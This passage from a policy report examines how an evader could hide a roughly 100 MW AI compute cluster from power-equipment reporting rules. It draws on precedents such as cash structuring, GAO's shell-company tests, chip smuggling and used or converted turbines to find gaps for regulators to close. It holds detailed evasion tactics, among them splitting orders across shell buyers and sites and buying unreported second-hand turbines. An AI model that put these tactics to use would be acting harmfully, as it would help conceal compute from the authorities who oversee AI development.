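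If eight unrelated companies had received the eight shipments, each would have taken about 277 tonnes on average. That is not unusual, since Mabee's list has several consignments at least that large, including one of 369 tonnes for a California wind farm. A search for CTC Property would have found at most one shipment. The model cluster would also leave fewer shipment records, because its 42 distribution transformers, at 13.8 tonnes each, would weigh about 580 tonnes, roughly two shipments of the xAI size.

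Even if the recipient changes, American import manifests still carry the shipper's name, the recipient's address, a party to notify on arrival, a description of the goods and the port. An analyst could group shipments by any of these. One record in Mabee's list names a freight forwarder, but the cargo description shows that the parts were for a geothermal plant in Hawaii. Other records don't reveal the end user. Mabee lists it as "indeterminate" for a 404-tonne consignment of power transformers that went to an intermediary.

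American customs rules also let an importer keep its own name and its suppliers' names out of public records for two years at a time, according to eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*. The weights and descriptions stay public, so an outsider would still know that the transformers had arrived. Customs officials keep the full record, so a government authority could do this kind of analysis much better than Oligarch Watch, if the law let it use customs data for the purpose and the names in the record were real.

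Ship manifests also miss anything made in the country or brought in by road. Oligarch Watch mentions that xAI had publicised other transformer purchases, from the South Korean company Hyosung Hico, which builds some of its components in the United States. The 2,218 tonnes do not include those purchases. Supplier reports could fill that gap, but an authority could add the two sets of purchases together only if both carried a name or address it could connect to xAI.

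## How has order splitting fared under other reporting rules?

Authorities in several fields have spent decades trying to add up transactions that people split to stay under a limit. The fields covered here are bank deposits, radioactive material, cold medicine, nuclear equipment and AI chips. None of these is much like a transformer, but the cases show how people respond to a threshold, who tends to notice the splitting, and how slowly the rules can change afterwards.

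### Cash below $10,000

American banks have to report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has not changed it since, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Customers can avoid a report by splitting the cash into smaller amounts across different days or banks, or among several people.

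By the mid-1980s drug traffickers were laundering money by splitting transactions to avoid reports, and appeals courts in several parts of the United States did not consider this a crime. Congress made it one in October 1986, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains. A person commits the offence, called structuring, by splitting a transaction, or helping to split one, to avoid a report, even if the money is legal.

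The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. The ban also covers payments to businesses outside finance that have their own duty to report. This makes it a useful precedent for supplier reporting, where ordinary sellers would file the reports.

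In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule covers transactions across a bank's branches and cash machines. But someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the limit, and so does someone who splits the cash between two banks on the same day, because each bank counts only its own transactions. The structuring offence covers both cases because it depends on the person's purpose, not on a daily total.

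Someone still has to notice the splitting, and it is usually the bank. Banks must file a suspicious activity report when a customer seems to be avoiding the reporting threshold, and they filed more than 500,000 of these in 2023. Bank staff told GAO that customers sometimes cancel a large deposit or split it on the spot when they learn about the paperwork.

Prosecutors had difficulty proving purpose. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that they had to show the defendant knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress removed the requirement to prove knowledge of illegality the same year. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

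That made the offence easier to enforce, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced it against many people who had done little else wrong. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audited IRS seizures in structuring cases. In the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could trace the source of the money, it was legal 91% of the time, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone. More recently, regulators told banks that a transaction near $10,000 is not suspicious merely because of its size, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*.

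Inflation has also led banks to report many routine transactions, since the 1972 threshold would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, 62% more than in 2002. Law enforcement agencies looked up only about 5.4% of the reports from the previous ten years through the main government portal. By 2025 the annual total had reached about 21.5 million, plus 4.8 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds, according to a letter by two members of Congress cited in Orrick (2026).

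Aggregating transactions also clutters the reports. Banks disagree about when they must record who is making a deposit. Some do so for every transaction, some from $500, and some only above $10,000. One large bank described combined reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators told GAO that such reports can group unrelated people together.

Raising the reporting threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, but about three-quarters of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. According to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026), the $10,000 threshold was still in force in July 2026, though the head of the Treasury's financial crime unit said officials might raise it.

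### Shell companies and radioactive sources

GAO has also tested order splitting by having its own investigators place the orders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states license the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Regulators rank quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity is enough to cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times the category 3 minimum.

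For category 1 and 2 sources, the seller must verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through its database, and a national system tracks each source. For category 3 sources, the seller can accept a copy of the licence. The line between categories 2 and 3 therefore works like a reporting threshold, and several orders below it can together exceed it.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes tests in which investigators set up three fictitious companies and leased empty premises for each. They did nothing to make the premises look like a working business, and applied for licences to hold a radioactive source just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited two of the sites and refused the licences. At the third, the official accepted the company's assurances without checking them and granted the licence. GAO altered that licence and got sellers to commit to supplying enough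 category 3 material to make a category 2 quantity.

In the next round, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. Two American sellers each shipped a category 3 source to a shell company. The investigators refused both parcels on delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. The regulator's account, NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, reports five shell companies with websites but no premises, and a third order that failed because somebody spotted the forgery.

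The failed order was apparently the one GAO tried to place with a foreign seller. That seller contacted the state regulator to check the licence, although American rules did not require this and doing so could only lose it a sale. The regulator realised the licence was fake and called the FBI.

Two successes in three orders is alarming, but the sample is very small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 9% to 99%, and even that assumes GAO picked its sellers at random. One of the three sellers made the call, compared with the 2% chance of notice per order in the earlier exposure calculation. But a company selling radioactive material has more reason to check its customers than one selling transformers.

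The NRC changed very little afterwards, though it reminded sellers that they could verify licences. According to NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions*, the commissioners accepted their staff's advice not to track category 3 sources nationally and not to add security requirements to stop buyers combining them into a category 2 quantity. The commissioners were "unable to reach a decision" on a narrower proposal to make sellers verify category 3 licences, and the agency dropped it on April 2, 2024, according to a Federal Register notice (2024).

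In its defence, the NRC bases its security rules on direct harm to health, and a federal task force found no significant gaps in the existing protections. GAO gives more weight to the billions of dollars that evacuation and clean-up could cost. In March 2026, GAO listed both of its 2022 recommendations as still open. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's June letter to the NRC's chairman, found that the agency had not carried out any priority recommendation in the past year. GAO first used an altered licence to arrange separate purchases that added up to a dangerous quantity in 2007, so the weakness has been public for nearly two decades.

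A regulator of power equipment could easily end up in the same position. Each item below the reporting threshold looks harmless, the danger comes from the total, and making sellers check every small order inconveniences honest customers.

### Cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits a buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and makes shops check identification and keep a log. People got around this by going from shop to shop, often in groups, each person buying a legal amount in each. Nobody could easily add up the purchases while the shops kept separate logs, often on paper.

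Many states then required shops to use a shared electronic system that blocks a sale if it would take the buyer over the limit. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) found that these systems helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories, because groups could recruit more buyers or use false identification. Nationally, police and other agencies recorded about 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, after the first sales restrictions. The number rose to about 15,000 by 2010, as group buying and a simpler small-batch method spread.

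Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. GAO concluded that this had probably contributed to a fall in meth lab incidents in those states, though other things were changing at the same time.

This is the best available evidence on pooling sellers' records, and it supports the earlier distinction between using several sellers and using several buyers. A shared database stops one person from splitting purchases among several shops, but it does much less to stop a group of people who each buy from one shop, unless somebody can show that they are working together.

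The second problem should be smaller for transformers, because a convincing shell buyer takes time and money to set up, whereas almost any adult can buy a box of tablets. But an evader with a large budget could probably afford the few shell buyers that the model cluster would need.

### Nuclear equipment

Buyers in nuclear procurement more closely resemble those who would evade reporting of power equipment for AI clusters. In the late 1970s Pakistan's uranium enrichment program needed inverters to supply high-frequency current to its centrifuges. Its buyers ordered them through intermediaries from the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. A member of Parliament asked questions about the order in 1978, and Britain added inverters to its list of controlled exports.

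The buyers then turned to small companies in Canada, which bought the components separately so that Pakistan could assemble the inverters itself. Canadian police seized a shipment in 1980, after others had already gone through. The buyers had split a machine into parts that the export list did not cover. Buyers could evade a power equipment rule in the same way if it covered complete generator sets but not turbines or generators sold separately.

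Other nuclear buyers have asked for equipment with specifications just below those that required a licence. Governments have responded by lengthening their control lists, and many have added catch-all controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it is for a weapons program. These controls can cover equipment just below the listed specifications, but only when someone on the selling side knows or suspects what it is for.

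International nuclear inspections had a similar weakness. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the original system concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and the shock led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Supplier countries also agreed in 1992 to control a long list of equipment with both nuclear and civilian uses.

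Baker finds no known major failures under the strongest version of the inspection system. Even under the weaker one, every program that inspectors missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. National intelligence agencies deserve some of the credit, because their tips help inspectors find secret sites. Purchase records are likewise most useful as one of several sources that can point to the same site.

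### AI chips

The American chip controls of October 2022 set their threshold by performance, not quantity. Even a single chip above the threshold needs a licence for export to China, so an evader gains no legal advantage by splitting an order. Sellers were the first to exploit the threshold. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower connections between chips so that it could sell them in China without a licence. The Commerce Department rewrote the rule a year later to cover them.

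Something similar would probably happen to a 50 MVA threshold on transformers. Manufacturers would offer a 49 MVA model, and many innocent customers would buy it to avoid the paperwork. An authority could then learn very little from an order just below the threshold.

Smugglers of the controlled chips have relied on intermediary companies. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California company founded shortly after the controls began. Prosecutors alleged that the company made at least 20 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia and was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. That December, the department announced that in a separate case a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

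At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, which would draw about 5 MW, a twentieth of the model cluster's load. An intermediary can evidently handle purchases worth far more than 42 distribution transformers and still find some willing sellers, at least for a while.

*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), draws on diversion schemes that officials had already seen. Its warning signs for sellers include a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a company with almost no online presence, an unknown installation address, and a freight forwarder or other unlikely business named as the final recipient. BIS recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it. These checks would work just as well on a shell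 company ordering transformers.

Another warning sign is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement on this, and ideally to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It calls for extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 MW or more. An evader could stay under that threshold by splitting the model cluster among twelve sites of just over 8 MW each, but would then have to hide all twelve.

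An evader who buys chips openly may have to prove to the chip seller that the site has transformers, and investigators could compare that statement with the equipment reports. The seller's check doesn't help if the chips are smuggled or the seller doesn't ask. It is also only advised and carries no reporting duty, although exporters may not deliberately avoid learning that a sale is illegal.

### A record made up mostly of failures

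Most of these cases are public because somebody was caught, so they don't show how often evasion works. Twenty cases in the court records would be consistent with 20 successful evasions if the authorities catch half of all attempts, and with 180 if they catch a tenth.

The 500,000 structuring reports don't show how common structuring is, because they include innocent customers, may count the same person several times, and leave out everybody who attracted no attention. Known cases may also overrepresent careless evaders. A company that ships to a freight forwarder while taking payment from somewhere else leaves an obvious mismatch that a better-prepared one might avoid.

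The same bias can make a verification system look good. An inspection system has no known failures if it catches every violation or if nobody discovers the ones it missed. Baker's finding is fairly reassuring for nuclear weapons, because a test, a defector or a change of government is likely to expose a long weapons program eventually. But a hidden AI cluster might run for a year or two, finish its work and be dismantled.

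GAO's tests avoid the problem because GAO knew about every attempt, including those that worked. The tests have weaknesses besides their size. The investigators used public information and, in 2016, bare premises, so a well-funded evader might have done better. But GAO could walk away when the foreign seller's call brought in the FBI, while a real buyer would have faced an investigation and perhaps had to explain two earlier purchases.

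No comparable test seems to exist for transformers or turbines, so any estimate of how often split orders for them would succeed is a guess.

### What carries over to power equipment

Each kind of threshold for power equipment has a rough counterpart in these cases.

| Threshold for power equipment | Closest comparison | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Unit rating or voltage | Chip performance, nuclear specifications | Sellers and buyers moved just below the line, and governments widened the rules |
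| Order value | Cash reports | Inflation turned a high threshold into a low one |
| Capacity per buyer, each seller counting alone | Category 3 radioactive sources | Two sellers delivered, and no system added the orders together |
| Capacity per buyer, with pooled records | Electronic tracking of pseudoephedrine | The system blocked individuals, but groups kept buying |
| Capacity per site | Visits before licensing, BIS's 10 MW line | Visits stopped two of three fictitious companies; no results are available for the 10 MW line |

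The cash and medicine cases are the weakest guides to splitting orders for power equipment. Banknotes and tablets are small, identical and easy to combine. Someone with ten bank accounts can spend from all of them without bringing the money together, and a month's supply of tablets fits in a bag. Transformers, even if many companies buy them, are useful to the evader only once a crew has installed them at one site or a few.

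Cash and medicine are more relevant to the small transformers, since a buyer could split an order for 42 of them among several companies, much as a purchase of tablets is split among several shoppers. Nuclear equipment and AI chips are better comparisons for the main transformers and turbines, because there are fewer sellers, each order is worth more, and the buyer may have a government's money and patience. If one seller refuses, such a buyer looks for another country, another intermediary or a way to buy the parts.

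Sellers of large equipment or their contractors usually go to the site anyway, so site visits look promising. But a technician commissioning a transformer is there to check that it works, while the officials who turned down GAO's companies were there to decide whether the business was real. A substation for a hidden cluster looks like any other substation, and if the chips haven't arrived yet, the technician may see nothing odd.

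An offence modelled on structuring would work only partly for power equipment. It would cover the engineer or broker who helps divide an order, and experience after *Ratzlaf* suggests that it should not require proof that the buyer knew splitting orders was illegal. But intent would be harder to prove than it is for nine deposits of $9,900, which have few innocent explanations. A competent engineer might choose four 30 MVA transformers anyway, for reliability or because they were available sooner, so prosecutors would probably need emails or a witness to show why the buyer chose them. The offence might deter private companies and their advisers, though not a state hiding its own cluster.

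Reports on power equipment would be easier to check than reports on cash because there would be far fewer of them, at least for large machines. The largest gas turbines sell in such small numbers that one official could read every report and telephone every buyer. A threshold low enough to catch distribution transformers would lose much of that advantage.

Governments, however, have been slow to close these gaps. Congress took 14 years to outlaw structuring after the Treasury set the cash threshold, and the NRC has still not closed the category 3 gap. Even the Commerce Department, which moved quickly by comparison, took a year to deal with the A800 and H800. In a year, an evader could order and install much of the model cluster's equipment. The cash laws let the Treasury act faster by ordering businesses in a particular area to report transactions above any amount it chooses, if it has reasonable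 grounds to think this is needed to prevent evasion. With a similar power, an authority that noticed a run of orders just below the reporting threshold could lower it in one region without waiting for a new law.

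## Could second-hand and converted turbines power a hidden cluster?

An evader can also buy second-hand turbines. If only manufacturers have to report sales, a turbine that left the factory in 2011 can be resold without a report from any manufacturer. The model cluster would need to generate 100 MW on site with used or rebuilt machines. That looks feasible in late 2026, but finding the machines would probably be harder than paying for them, because many legitimate data center builders want the same ones.

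### Prices and waits in late 2026

On November 9, 2026, Reuters reported that developers were searching worldwide for used gas turbines, restarting mothballed ones and turning to converted jet engines. The main figures appear in *Data centers de IA recorrem a turbinas usadas*, from the Brazilian newspaper Estadão, and in Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026). A Wood Mackenzie analyst says a new turbine ordered in the United States takes an average of about six years to arrive. One firm in the trade says used turbines in good condition sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per MW and refurbished ones for about $1.3 million. The consultancy Aurora Energy Research puts new ones at $2 million to $2.5 million per MW.

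The six-year wait is consistent with GE Vernova's order book. The company has orders and reservations for 122 GW and makes about 20 GW a year, according to *Shortage of Turbines Drives Market for Second-Hand Market for AI Data Centers* (Duprey, 2026). At that rate the queue would take about six years to clear, or somewhat less if output rises to 30 GW a year by 2030 as planned. GE Vernova's chief executive described its aeroderivative turbines as sold out so far.

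At these prices, generation for the model cluster would cost:

| Type of turbine | Price per MW | 100 MW | 116 MW, with one 14.5 MW unit in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $2–2.5 million | $200–250 million | $232–290 million |
| Used, in good condition | $1.5–1.7 million | $150–170 million | $174–197 million |
| Refurbished | $1.3 million | $130 million | $151 million |
| Used, at the price of one recent sale | $0.43 million | $43 million | $50 million |

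These are rough prices from people in the business, not a public record of sales. Refurbished turbines cost less than used ones, which is odd because repairs should raise a machine's price. The two figures may describe different machines, such as newer ones that can run as they are and older ones that needed rebuilding.

Whole power stations can be cheaper still. Duprey reports that the power company Vistra paid about $4 billion for 5,500 MW of mostly efficient gas plants, or $0.73 million per MW. Another company, NRG, is selling older plants at about $1.4 million per MW. But an evader might pay more for a movable turbine, because regulators and grid operators already know where the power stations are.

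### The sale at $0.43 million per MW

The cheapest entry in the table comes from a broker who told Reuters that two used 14.5 MW turbines had recently sold for $12.5 million together. Both were made by Solar Turbines, which specialises in small industrial machines. The broker said a new pair would cost about $35 million and take five years to arrive.

That works out at $1.2 million per MW new, about half of Aurora's figure, so part of the gap would exist even if the machines were new. At the middle of each range, a good used turbine costs 3.7 times as much per MW as the pair that sold. The difference between the two new prices accounts for a factor of about 1.9, which leaves a factor of about two for age, condition and the price the seller was willing to accept.

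The new prices may differ because a "turbine" can mean the bare machine, the machine with its generator, or a finished installation with fuel equipment, cooling, switchgear and construction. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt ($0.6 million per MW) by the end of 2027. It also estimates that the turbine makes up 20–30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity from steam. Together, these figures imply a cost of $2 million to $3 million per MW for the whole plant, close to Aurora's price for a "turbine". If Aurora's figure includes much of the plant, the used prices quoted beside it may too, and an evader who paid $0.43 million per MW would still have a lot to buy.

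Condition probably explains much of the rest. The broker behind the sale has also advertised a similar 15 MW machine from 2015, which is idle in Asia, has run for 28,900 hours and is approaching its first major overhaul. It also produces power at 50 Hz, whereas American equipment uses 60 Hz. An American buyer would have to ship it, overhaul it and either convert it or build the whole site to run at 50 Hz. An off-grid data center could run at 50 Hz, so an evader might not mind a mismatch that puts other buyers off.

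An expired advertisement listed a 25 MW mobile turbine from 2012 at a similarly low price of $9.9 million, or $0.40 million per MW, although it may predate the recent rise in prices. The price of the cheap pair therefore looks more like the going rate for bare machines that need work than an outlier. The buyer paid $6.25 million for each machine, while a refurbished 14.5 MW unit at $1.3 million per MW would cost $18.9 million. The buyer could spend another $12.6 million per machine on overhaul, transport and installation before losing the advantage.

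### What a refurbished turbine lacks

To refurbish a turbine, a shop takes it apart, inspects it for cracks and wear, and repairs or replaces damaged parts. The hot section, where fuel burns and the gas hits the first rows of blades, usually needs the most attention. The shop then balances the rotor, replaces bearings and seals, often updates the controls, and tests the machine.

EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie named hot-section parts, particularly blades grown from a single crystal of metal to withstand the heat, as one of the limits on making new turbines. Repair shops need some of the same parts, so the shortage that sends buyers to the secondary market may also slow refurbishment.

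Even after a good overhaul, a buyer has to trust the previous owner's records of running hours, starts and repairs. *AI数据中心缺电 二手燃气轮机市场火热* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists maintenance records, remaining life and later servicing as the main uncertainties. A resold turbine may also come without support from the maker. One listing offers two overhauled 10 MW turbines from 2011, dismantled, "as is" and with the warranty expired. The buyer would have to reassemble them to find out how good the overhaul was.

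An evader could make do with turbines that have too little life left for most utilities, because a hidden cluster may only need to run for a year or two, while a utility wants decades of service. If the major overhaul on the 2015 machine is due at 30,000 hours, a common interval for turbines of this kind, the machine can run continuously for about 46 more days before the overhaul and could run for another 3.4 years after it.

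Small turbines also use more fuel than large plants for the same output. If they turn 35% of the energy in their gas into electricity, the model cluster would burn roughly 23 million cubic feet of gas a day. A large combined-cycle plant, at about 60%, would burn roughly 13 million. Trucks could not easily deliver 23 million cubic feet a day, so the site would need a substantial pipeline connection. The gas company would then know that an unfamiliar customer was using as much fuel as a small power station.

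Older and converted machines can also pollute more. Elon Musk's xAI has installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 data center, and state permits allow them to emit more than the other generators on the site, according to Radar Digital's *Retired aircraft engines generate power for AI data centers* (2026). Reuters names permits as one cause of delay. An evader who applies for a permit also creates a record, but running the turbines without one gives environmental inspectors a reason to visit.

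Pope (2026) reports in *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers* that The New York Times found xAI's eight units through those permits and satellite images. No seller had to report anything. A hidden site would be harder to find because nobody would know where to look, but turbines running day and night still give off heat, noise and exhaust.

### How many machines, and of how many kinds?

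Seven 14.5 MW turbines would give the model cluster 101.5 MW, with nothing in reserve. The number of extra turbines the evader needs depends on how often they break down. The next table assumes that breakdowns are independent and that each turbine is available either 95% or 90% of the time. Those percentages are illustrative, and a badly maintained turbine could be available much less often.

| Turbines bought | Cost at $6.25 million each | Time at full power, if each is available 95% of the time | Time at full power, if each is available 90% of the time |
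|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $44 million | 70% | 48% |
| 8 | $50 million | 94% | 81% |
| 9 | $56 million | 99% | 95% |

A commercial operator would want nine or more turbines. An evader might settle for seven or eight, because losing one of seven still leaves 87 MW, enough for about 87,000 H100-equivalents.

The advertised output may be too high, though. The sales sheet for the 15 MW machine in Asia also gives a rated power of 11,989 kW, a fifth lower. Turbines produce less in hot weather and at altitude, so sellers can quote different figures for the same machine. If each turbine produced 12 MW, the evader would need nine of them, before adding any reserve.

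Regulators who set a size threshold for generators would also have to decide whether it applies to continuous or peak output. FTAI Aviation, which repairs and leases jet engines, also converts them into generators that produce 23 MW continuously and 25 MW at their peak. A rule covering generators of 25 MW or more would include these only if it used peak output.

Seven matching turbines may be difficult to find, and some builders no longer look for matching units. According to 凤凰网, an American supplier told Reuters about a site with more than 100 small turbines of various makes and models. Mixing turbines is therefore possible, at least for a builder with a large maintenance budget.

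Each additional turbine model needs its own spare parts, tools, control software and overhaul schedule. The owner of seven identical turbines can keep one set of critical spares and strip a broken machine to repair the other six. With four models, the owner may need four sets of spares and several groups of specialists. Reserve capacity also has to cover the loss of the biggest unit, and engineers have to adjust the different machines to share sudden changes in load without a grid to steady them. For an evader, the extra specialists add expense and are more people who could reveal the cluster.

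### Converted jet engines

A conversion avoids some of these problems. The Missouri company ProEnergy overhauls the core of a General Electric engine used on the Boeing 747 and adds newly made parts for generating electricity. Each unit produces 48 MW, according to *Aircraft engines to power data centers* (Himmelstein, 2026), and ProEnergy sells them in blocks of two. One block would produce 96 MW, very nearly what the model cluster needs. FTAI uses a smaller engine from the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, so the model cluster would need five of its generators, plus one in reserve.

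Converters can deliver much sooner than the six-year average for new turbines. In April 2026 ProEnergy agreed to supply 13 units to Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, by summer 2027. FTAI's joint venture with Jereh took a $1.465 billion order in July and expects to finish delivery by November 2027. Сизов (2026), in *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни*, cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy that a developer using jet-based units could start up a data center in 24 months.

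The price of conversions is less clear. In FTAI Aviation's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), an analyst asked whether they still sold for $1 million to $2.5 million per MW. Managers declined to give a number but described the economics as unchanged. At those prices, 100 MW would cost $100 million to $250 million, so an evader would be paying mainly for speed and the supplier's backing.

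Converted turbines have a short record in this role. Pope reports that one ProEnergy turbine had logged 750 hours at a Houston power plant by 2023, which is about a month of continuous running. FTAI planned its commercial launch for the fourth quarter of 2026. It also plans a combined-cycle version and equipment to reduce emissions, which suggests early buyers will have to do without both.

Known deals give some idea of this market's scale. Besides the conversions, New Fortress Energy has agreed to lease an American company ten mobile turbines it already owns, according to Offshore Engineer's *New Fortress Energy Strikes US Power Deal, Keeps FLNG Restart Target* (2026).

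| Deal | Machines | Capacity | Equivalent in model clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTAI's contracts for 2027 and 2028 | More than 100 converted engines | Over 2,300 MW | 23 |
| ProEnergy's sale to Crusoe | 13 converted engines | 650 MW | 6 or 7 |
| xAI in Mississippi | 8 converted engines from ProEnergy | About 380 MW, if each produces 48 MW | Nearly 4 |
| New Fortress Energy's lease | 10 mobile turbines | Up to 300 MW | 3 |

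Together they come to about 3,600 MW. The model cluster would need less than 3% as much.

### Does heavy demand help or hurt an evader?

Demand on this scale makes an evader's purchases somewhat easier to hide. A few years ago, a stranger trying to buy several used turbines for a data center would have stood out. Now a public notice seeks 40 used turbines of 15 to 45 MW each, at least 600 MW in total, in any condition, for rebuilding in the United States. An evader seeking seven small machines would look modest by comparison.

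Buying from several suppliers no longer looks odd either. Crusoe has ordered 650 MW from ProEnergy, nearly 1,000 MW from GE Vernova, according to TechSpot, and 1,200 MW from Boom Supersonic, according to SemiAnalysis. It had no need to hide anything and has publicised some of the orders. A regulator looking for split orders would find many buyers like Crusoe, who use several suppliers because no single one can deliver everything soon enough.

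But any one firm may have only a few such buyers. The head of the American repair business of Sulzer, a Swiss engineering company, told Reuters that somebody asks every few weeks for a used turbine to put in a data center. That is perhaps 10 to 25 inquiries a year. A manager could remember most of them and easily report them all to an authority.

Heavy demand also leaves fewer used turbines to buy. Worldwide orders for new turbines stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while factories could make 60 to 70 GW a year. Even a small fraction of the buyers who can't get new turbines could buy up all the used ones. Experts cited by Reuters think used machines can solve only part of the shortage, according to Открытые системы's *Дата-центры становятся крупными потребителями газовых турбин* (2026).

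Nobody appears to have published a count of used turbines for sale, but past orders suggest that modern ones are scarce. S&P Global figures, apparently for the United States, show orders of 66 GW in 2000 and no more than 11 GW in any later year through 2023. Many of the larger machines now coming up for resale must therefore be about 25 years old. Small turbines from factories and oil fields may be easier to find because they follow a different cycle.

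Old jet engines are also becoming scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* warned in December 2025 that converters were running out of engines. FTAI says that airlines are keeping their aircraft longer, so few engines of the type it converts are retiring. Airlines also want parts from the engines that do retire. Pope describes a British company that bought three of these engines to dismantle and found enough usable parts to put one back into service.

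Shell buyers face the same disadvantage here as in the queue for new transformers. FTAI's unnamed hyperscaler customer (a very large cloud company) signed a five-year supply agreement, paid a significant advance and agreed to pay more as production proceeds. A used-turbine dealer with one machine and several bidders may ask fewer questions.

For a 100 MW cluster, the evader's cover probably matters more than the shortage of turbines. The evader needs only two or three large converted turbines, or seven to nine small ones, and can afford to outbid other buyers. At the earlier figure of $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion. Good used turbines would add about 5% to that, or about 10% at double the price.

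That advantage disappears for a much larger cluster. A 1,000 MW site would need at least 69 of the 14.5 MW turbines or 44 of FTAI's generators. FTAI aims to make 100 generators a year, so the evader would be one of its largest customers. It would have to keep the purchase hidden even though FTAI reports its big orders to investors.

A state could also convert engines from its own retired military aircraft. *Air power* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2026) estimates that engines from retired military aircraft stored in Arizona could in theory produce up to 40,000 MW. The planes have been out of service for more than a decade on average, some engines may be missing or stripped, and the small helicopter engines might cost more to convert than they are worth. Still, 1% of that total would power four model clusters. A government with a similar store of old aircraft would not have to buy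 the engines, but it would need people who could convert them.

### The sellers that a duty on makers would miss

A reporting duty on makers would cover part of the secondary market, because some makers resell their own machines. Solar Turbines offers used, refurbished and low-hour turbines through its *Pre-owned Equipment* program. If the duty applied to all of a maker's sales, the company would have to report these sales too.

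Reporting by turbine manufacturers alone would miss sales through independent firms. A repair shop may buy a worn turbine, rebuild it and sell it on, and the original manufacturer might learn of the new owner only when that owner needed parts, if at all. Even a rule that covered every seller might miss brokers, who may arrange a sale without ever owning the turbine, and online marketplaces, which may only publish the advertisement. Requiring brokers and repair shops to report would fill much of this gap, but it would also cover many small businesses.

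A reporting rule might or might not cover converters, depending on how it defines a maker. A rule that covered anyone who assembles a generator set would include ProEnergy, which presented its contract with Crusoe as a manufactured equipment package. If the rule covered only the company that built the engine, General Electric would have to report instead, even though it may have sold that engine to an airline decades earlier.

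Packagers buy turbines, combine them with generators and controls, and sell or operate the finished units. They cause the same problem as the power developers described earlier, because the turbine maker would name only the packager in its report. In July 2026 one packager ordered 76 new turbines from Baker Hughes, totalling about 1.3 GW, for a range of data center and oil and gas projects, according to Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order*. Only the packager could tell an authority where each turbine went, and 6 of the 76 would be enough to power the model cluster.

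Leasing could leave no sale to report. New Fortress Energy's ten turbines could power three model clusters, but the company will still own them when the lease ends. The ban on "transfer" in Executive Order 14421 is a better template for covering leases than a rule about orders, if the regulations make clear that a lease counts as a transfer. A buyer could also acquire a company that already owns turbines, and their recorded owner would not change.

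Having the reporting rules cover generators separately, as suggested earlier for new turbines, would also help with converted jet engines. It would not help with complete used sets, such as the 15 MW machine in Asia, because they already include a generator.

A rule that covered every sale and lease of a gas turbine would still leave other ways to generate power. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reports that developers are also turning to packaged boilers and steam turbines, with some gas turbine deliveries now due in 2032. The gas engines described earlier are another option, and the Finnish company Wärtsilä alone has taken about 3 GW of engine orders from American data centers since spring 2025. If the rule were based on generating capacity, whatever the type of machine, regulators would not have to add each substitute to a list after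 evaders had started using it.

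## Could refurbished transformers and switchgear replace new orders?

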